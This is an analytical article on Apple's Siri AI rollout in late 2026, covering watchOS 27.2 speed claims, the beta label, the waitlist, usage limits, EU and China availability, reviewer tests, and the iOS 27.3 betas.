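Apple's notes for the watch list "faster responses", as Levytam (2026) reports in *watchOS 27.2 Release Notes*. Neither Levytam nor Chawake says how much faster the responses are or why. The gain could be a tenth of a second or several seconds, and it may not apply to every request.

Since outlets reported the speed-up only for the watch, Apple probably improved something specific to it, such as its connection to the phone. But the phone's update could also be the cause, because people generally install both updates together and the phone does much of the processing. Another possible cause is a change to Apple's servers, which doesn't require an update to either device.

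Nobody seems to have published before-and-after timings since 26 October. Early coverage mostly repeated Apple's claim. Tsai's *watchOS 27.2* (2026), posted the day after the release, links to Apple's notes but includes no user experiences. The claim is still plausible, because Siri AI had obvious problems on the watch in the summer and Apple had good reason to keep working on them.

### Other 27.2 changes on the watch

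Most of the update's other Siri AI changes are also available on the watch. Christoffel advises people to install iOS 27.2 on the iPhone before they update the watch. Apple doesn't say how each feature divides the work, so the last column of the table is partly inference.

| Change | Works on the watch | What it probably needs from the iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation recall | Yes | A search of past conversations |
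| More personal data | Yes | The data itself, such as Safari history "from your phone" |
| Excluded Apps | Yes | Possibly the phone's own list of excluded apps |
| Five more languages | Yes | Models that support the language |
| New look for Apple Music | Yes | Nothing |

If this is right, someone who updates only the watch may miss most of the benefit, because the phone does the searching. Updating only the iPhone might bring some of the new answers to a watch running an old version of watchOS.

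### A test that would settle it

To find out whether 27.2 made Siri AI faster, someone could time the same requests on the same watch before and after the update. Updating the phone and the watch separately would also show which of them was responsible:

1. Time the requests with both devices on the older software.
2. Install iOS 27.2 on the iPhone, leave it a few days to finish indexing, and time them again.
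3. Install watchOS 27.2 and time them a third time.

The requests should require different work from the system. Setting a timer needs no personal data and only a minimal reply. A question about the next eclipse needs the web, and one about seat numbers needs a search of the user's mail. If only the seat number request became faster, the improvement would probably be in the mail search.

The tester could film the watch with another phone and measure the time from the last word of the question to the first word of the answer. Failed requests should be counted separately, because if an update made Siri AI answer slowly where it used to fail, the average time for successful requests could rise even though Siri AI had improved.

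Response times vary, so each request needs to be repeated. If they typically differ from their average by about 2 seconds (the standard deviation), then with 20 attempts before the update and 20 after, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2 × √(2/20), or about 0.6 seconds. A difference of less than about 1.3 seconds could then easily be due to chance.

The tester should run each round twice with the watch on Wi-Fi, once with the iPhone beside it and once with the iPhone switched off. This would also show which requests work without the phone. If the timer works but the eclipse question doesn't, the watch can handle simple commands alone and needs the phone for the rest.

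Most owners can no longer do the first round, because Apple doesn't let them reinstall an older version of watchOS. They could instead borrow an identical watch that hasn't been updated and pair each watch in turn with the same iPhone. That would isolate the effect of the watch's own software, provided the updated watch runs 27.2 and not a 27.3 beta. Testing both on the same day would reduce the chance that a change to Apple's servers affects the result.

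## The beta label, availability and reliability

The long delays on the Apple Watch occurred in test versions of watchOS, but the Siri AI that Apple released to the public in September is also a beta. People who never joined a test program may therefore still be using test software, even though iOS 27 is a finished product.

### Where Apple uses the word

Apple announced in June that Siri AI would be "available as a beta to users later this year". The iOS 27 release notes, as reprinted by 9to5Mac, are less direct about its beta status. The Siri AI entry begins with the statement that the new Siri "is rolling out to users", which describes the gradual release rather than how finished the product is.

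Apple seems to have kept the beta label after the 27.2 updates. A copy of its main support page on Apple Intelligence from 7 November, twelve days after the release, still refers to "Siri AI (Beta)". The page was partly out of date, as its list of features omits Suggested Actions in Messages, which arrived with 27.2. But Apple had kept other parts current, such as the entry for the iPhone Duo, and there is no report that it dropped the label.

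Apple doesn't give an end date for the beta or an accuracy target on that page. The beta label covers everything Siri AI does, from setting a timer to finding a bank statement, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

The original Siri also launched as a beta, in 2011, and lost the label two years later with iOS 7, according to PhoneArena's *Apple is reportedly slipping a quiet warning into your iPhone about Siri* (2026). If Siri AI followed the same timeline, it would remain a beta until late 2028.

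### The 2024 promise and the settlement

Apple first previewed most of these abilities in June 2024. MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026) lists personal context, onscreen awareness and deeper control of apps. In Apple's demonstration, an iPhone user asked Siri about their mother's flight and lunch reservation, and Siri found the details in Mail and Messages.

Apple used the new Siri to advertise the iPhone 16 that autumn, although the phone went on sale without it. In March 2025, Apple postponed the features, saying that they were taking longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them in the coming year (TidBITS, 2025).

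Customers then brought a class action accusing Apple of false advertising. By May 2026, Apple had agreed to pay $250 million to settle it, so no court decided whether the advertisements were false. The settlement is less than a day's profit for Apple, which earned about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year.

The features reached the public on 14 September 2026, two years and three months after the first demonstration.

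### Fair warning or cover for a late product

Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported in May that internal versions of iOS 27 carried the beta label, and that the label might stay on the public release. MacRumors took this to mean that Apple would be telling customers the overhaul was "essentially unfinished, even after more than two years of development".

A charitable reading of the beta label is that Apple learned from 2025. It had once advertised features that didn't exist, but now it was warning people that the features it released would sometimes fail. The warning was accurate, since nearly every reviewer found bugs. Early builds also had a switch for opting out, according to iClarified's *Apple Could Launch Overhauled Siri With a 'Beta' Tag* (2026).

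PhoneArena was less charitable, arguing that Siri had worked like half-finished software for most of 15 years, with or without a beta label, so bringing the label back changed little. Apple, already two years late, also has an obvious reason to want the label, because it can say it has delivered and answer any complaint about quality by pointing out that the product is a beta.

The two readings are compatible, and the available evidence doesn't reveal Apple's motive. The label would have done little to protect Apple from the 2025 lawsuit, which concerned features it had advertised but not shipped. It would be more useful against complaints that a feature works badly. Whether the label gives customers fair warning depends partly on whether they see it before buying a phone for Siri AI.

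Apple could weaken the case for the second reading by publishing the standard Siri AI must meet before the beta label comes off. Without a published standard, the company can keep the label for as long as is convenient.

### Six languages

Siri AI worked only in English at launch. On 9 September, five days before the release, Apple promised support for French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Apple added these languages as promised in the 27.2 updates.

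Apple's support page lists 16 languages for the other Apple Intelligence features, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Siri AI still doesn't support ten of them, including German, Italian and both forms of Chinese.

Apple also requires the device and Siri to use the same supported language. A German speaker in Zurich who is willing to talk to Siri in English therefore has to switch the whole phone to English, including the menus. After the language is changed, Apple Intelligence may stop working until the phone has downloaded the new language.

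The added languages matter less in Europe than the list suggests. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) noted that EU users were still left out. A French speaker can use Siri AI on an iPhone in Montreal, but only on a Mac or a Vision Pro in Paris.

### The waitlist

Users who installed iOS 27 in September had to join a waitlist before they could use Siri AI, as MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) had reported three weeks earlier. The phone would show an estimated wait, which Apple could adjust from its servers according to demand and capacity, and would notify the user when Siri AI was ready. Some testers had waited up to a week during the summer.

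*Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* (Wankhede, 2026) explained that the waitlist was still slowing the rollout a week after the launch. Some people didn't see the option to join. iGeeksBlog suggested setting Siri's language to American English, which several users said had made the option appear.

Apple relaxed the waitlist in early November. Chawake (2026), in *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI*, reported on 6 November that owners of eligible iPhones could download the assistant immediately. However, AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) reported that Apple had changed a support document to limit the waitlist to periods of high demand. AppleInsider tried to get access that Friday morning and succeeded at once, though a single attempt can't show how often demand is high.

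The queue nearly disappeared eleven days after 27.2 came out, but the coverage doesn't connect the two. Apple controls the queue from its servers, so it could have shortened the wait without an update. The queue was evidently a way to ration capacity, so the change suggests that Apple now has enough servers for ordinary demand, not that Siri AI has become more accurate.

### Usage limits

Apple can also limit how much each person uses Siri AI. In June, it mentioned daily limits for some features. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026) gave AI image generation as an example and added that most paid iCloud+ plans would raise the limits.

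In September, Apple named Siri AI among the features that would have daily usage limits. According to iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026), the news came in a support article and a footnote to an announcement about health features on new watches. Apple hadn't said when the limits would begin, how large they would be or what extra use would cost.

Apple's own pages disagree about whether the limits have started.

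| Apple page | Are there limits now? | Is extra access on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Article on usage limits, September copy | No, Apple will introduce them "in the future" | Not yet |
| Main Apple Intelligence page, 7 November copy | Yes, Siri AI is "subject to daily usage limits" | Not yet |

The pages may date from different stages of the rollout. If so, the limits began sometime in the autumn, and Apple hadn't yet updated one article when it wrote the other.

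In the September article, Apple says that someone who reaches a limit gets the feature back after a "time out period". The limit can vary with factors such as the complexity of the request and demand on the system. A question that requires several searches and a long answer may use more of the allowance than a question about the weather, and the same question may use more on a busy day. Users can't plan around the limit unless the phone shows them how much of their allowance is left.

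The limits apply to features that rely on server models. Apple doesn't say in either document whether Siri AI can still set timers after a user reaches the limit, though it would make sense if it could, since a timer hardly needs a server.

### Why EU iPhones don't have it

Apple announced on the same day in June that it would leave Siri AI out of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 in the European Union. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies can favor their own services. EU users don't get Siri AI on the Apple Watch either, because the watch needs an iPhone that has it.

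The law requires Apple to give other companies free access to the iPhone features that its own services use. It also lets Apple protect system security, as long as the protections are strictly necessary and proportionate. The European Commission, which enforces the law, had applied it to iOS and iPadOS by 2024 but not to macOS, which probably explains why people in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac.

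Apple says the regulators' interpretation would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps from the day Siri AI launched. Another company's assistant could then read and send messages, open files and make purchases. Apple cites research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

Apple says it proposed a compromise called Trusted System Agent, an intermediary on the device through which other assistants could safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU first, then phase in the intermediary over 18 months. Apple says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

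That account comes from Apple, one side of the negotiation. Apple calls the regulators' interpretation "extreme" but doesn't quote the Commission or any document from the talks, so its statement doesn't show whether the Commission objected to the intermediary, the 18 months or something else.

An obvious objection to the delay is that Siri AI could have had exclusive access to the iPhone's personal data for up to a year and a half, and users might have settled on it before a competitor could offer the same thing. In July, Engadget's reviewer described typing the name of a television series into Siri and getting the episode they had last watched in a streaming app. The reviewer noted that Claude and ChatGPT can't do this because they aren't built into the phone.

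Apple's security concern is also reasonable, because a hijacked assistant with access to messages and payments could do serious damage. But this is a reason for strict conditions on every company's assistant, including Siri AI. The statement doesn't show that the Commission would have refused such conditions.

EU iPhone owners get other new Apple Intelligence features, such as photo editing and the redesigned Image Playground. In June, Apple had no timeline for adding Siri AI to iPhones in the EU. Developers there can't test their iPhone apps with it, so some of those apps may lack support for Siri AI even in countries where it is available.

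### Mainland China

Apple Intelligence isn't available at all in mainland China, because Apple is still working through regulatory requirements there. Whether a device is affected depends on where its owner bought it, where it is now and the country of the owner's Apple Account. The table combines these rules with those for the EU.

| Situation | Siri AI |
|---|---|
| iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch in the EU | No |
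| Mac or Vision Pro in the EU | Yes |
| Any device bought in mainland China | No |
| Device bought elsewhere, now in mainland China, with a mainland account | No |
| The same device with an account from another country | Yes, under Apple's rule |

A business traveler from Singapore can therefore keep using Siri AI in Shanghai, but a student from Shanghai can't use it in Singapore on a phone bought in Shanghai. Apple says devices already bought in mainland China will get a "core set" of features once it can offer Apple Intelligence there, but it doesn't say whether that set will include Siri AI.

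### Going back to Siri Classic

People who don't like Siri AI can turn it off and return to Siri Classic. This makes the beta easier to defend, because users can install iOS 27 and its security fixes without having to rely on an unfinished assistant.

They lose the new abilities but should keep the rest of Apple Intelligence, such as notification summaries. Apple's support page lists the earlier Writing Tools as available to "users without Siri AI writing support", so they can still use those tools to proofread or rewrite text.

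Going back to the old version makes most sense for someone who mainly uses Siri for quick commands, which several reviewers found the new version handles worse.

### David Pogue's 125 requests

The largest published test of Siri AI is David Pogue's, which he ran in launch week. He had used the beta all summer and wanted to see how often the finished iOS 27 got things right. His 125 requests ranged from "What's my driver's license number?", which has one correct answer, to "What are people waiting on me for?", which requires Siri AI to read through messages and judge which ones need a reply.

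In a follow-up on 28 September, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, Pogue (2026) called the result "*so* much better than you think". In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell agreed that "Siri AI really works" and noted some surprising successes and a few failures. Snell thought the failures showed where Apple should work next, especially on connecting Siri AI to more apps, including Health.

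None of these summaries gives a score. Christoffel's headline refers to more than 100 things Siri AI can do. If that is a count of the requests that succeeded, the success rate was above 80 percent. Someone who makes ten requests a day would have, on average, two failures a day at 80 percent and one every two days at 95 percent. Many people would give up on an assistant that failed twice a day but keep using one that failed every two days.

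Even an exact score would cover only one person's requests on one phone. Pogue chose the requests himself after spending a summer learning what Siri AI could do, and a beginner might ask for things it can't do. The results would also depend on which apps a person uses.

For the follow-up, Pogue published 24 hours of his own Siri history. At dinner with friends, he asked which three old women in Greek mythology shared one eye, and Siri AI correctly named the Graeae. He also photographed the bill and had the phone work out what each person owed. The log includes failures too, but he chose a hectic day to show the assistant's potential, so the log is weak evidence of what an average day is like.

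No one is known to have repeated the 125 requests on 27.2. A repeat should compare the results for each request as well as the totals. If 12 requests that had failed now worked and 3 that had worked now failed, the improvement would probably be real, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time if the update made no difference. A language model's answers to the same question can also vary from day to day, so the tester should try each request several times on both versions.

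### What other reviewers found

Reviewers of the test versions were already fairly positive. In June, Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's own claims* (2026) repeated Apple's three main demonstrations on the first developer beta: finding concert tickets, planning a themed meal for a party and comparing files on a Mac. Nearly everything worked. This is a useful check on Apple's honesty after 2024, but a company is likely to make sure that the examples it shows on stage work.

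A Techlicious reviewer spent two weeks in July comparing the beta with the old Siri. The reviewer asked Siri AI to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked about other alarms around that time. Siri AI listed alarms at 7:33 and 7:36 and turned them on when asked. The reviewer called Siri AI "a clear step up" but unfinished. *The New Siri AI*, another summer review, found it "reliably intelligent" despite bugs, and good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday questions, though dictation still felt a bit behind.

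*Siri AI Beta* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Viticci as saying that he first tried to replace Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other long tasks, with Siri AI, but concluded that this was the wrong approach. He said the best models from other companies were "in a completely different league", but Siri AI was "dramatically better" at the things people normally ask Siri to do, such as setting several timers with one command.

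After the September release, complaints were mostly about small tasks. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) called the assistant "*really* capable" but found that it took several seconds to pause audio, which he thought should be instant. This may be because the old Siri could match "pause" to a fixed command, while Siri AI may first use a language model to interpret it.

*Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026) describes a similar experience. The blogger asked Siri AI whether she had ever given money to the makers of an app called Blip. In a second or two, it found their thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate. Siri AI had failed to find completed reminders in Techlicious's July test, so this ability may have improved since. But the blogger also relies on Siri for all sorts of tasks on long walks, where she found it had become "very hit or miss" with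 iOS 27.

*4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 8 November 2026) is the source most likely to assess 27.2. Persaud found Siri AI better than in the past but "still clearly in a testing phase", with inconsistent bugs in how and when it works.

| Reviewer | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cult of Mac | First developer beta, June | Nearly all of Apple's demonstrations worked |
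| Techlicious | iOS 27 beta, July | Clearly better than the old Siri, but unfinished |
| Pogue | Public iOS 27, September | Very positive, with a few failures in 125 requests |
| Heer | Public iOS 27, September | Capable, but slow to pause audio |
| podfeet | iOS 27, published four days after 27.2 | Fast personal search, unreliable on walks |
| Persaud | Published 13 days after 27.2, exact version unclear | Better, with inconsistent bugs |

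The last two reviews appeared after 27.2 but may describe experiences from before it, so neither is good evidence of what the update changed. Throughout the period, reviewers were most impressed when Siri AI found something in their own data and most irritated when it was slow or unreliable at simple commands. Engadget's reviewer, however, liked using it for timers.

### What is coming in iOS 27.3

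Apple began testing iOS 27.3 a week after it released 27.2, and 27.3 was still in beta in late November. Hardy (2026) reports in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* that the first beta lets developers begin connecting their apps to Siri AI. Apple had described the tools for this in June, but if developers couldn't fully use them until November, that would explain why so few third-party apps visibly supported Siri AI in the autumn.

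The second beta now lets Siri AI use Health data and the whole of a webpage in Safari, according to Levytam's *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (2026). The Health connection fills one of the gaps that Snell noticed in Pogue's results. It also gives Siri AI access to more sensitive information, because health records can include medications, menstrual cycles and heart problems.

With access to the full page, Siri AI could answer questions about a long article without the user scrolling to the relevant paragraph. For example, it might find the baking time at the bottom of a recipe while the screen shows only the introduction.

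Levytam also reports that the second beta adds daily AI usage limits tied to iCloud+ tiers. Heavy users would then have to pay for an assistant that Apple still calls a beta, unless Apple removes the label first.

*5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) lists further Siri AI improvements and two Apple Watch features, Live Rewind and Siri Recap. Apple can still change or remove any of these before the release, just as it held back Suggested Actions from iOS 27.
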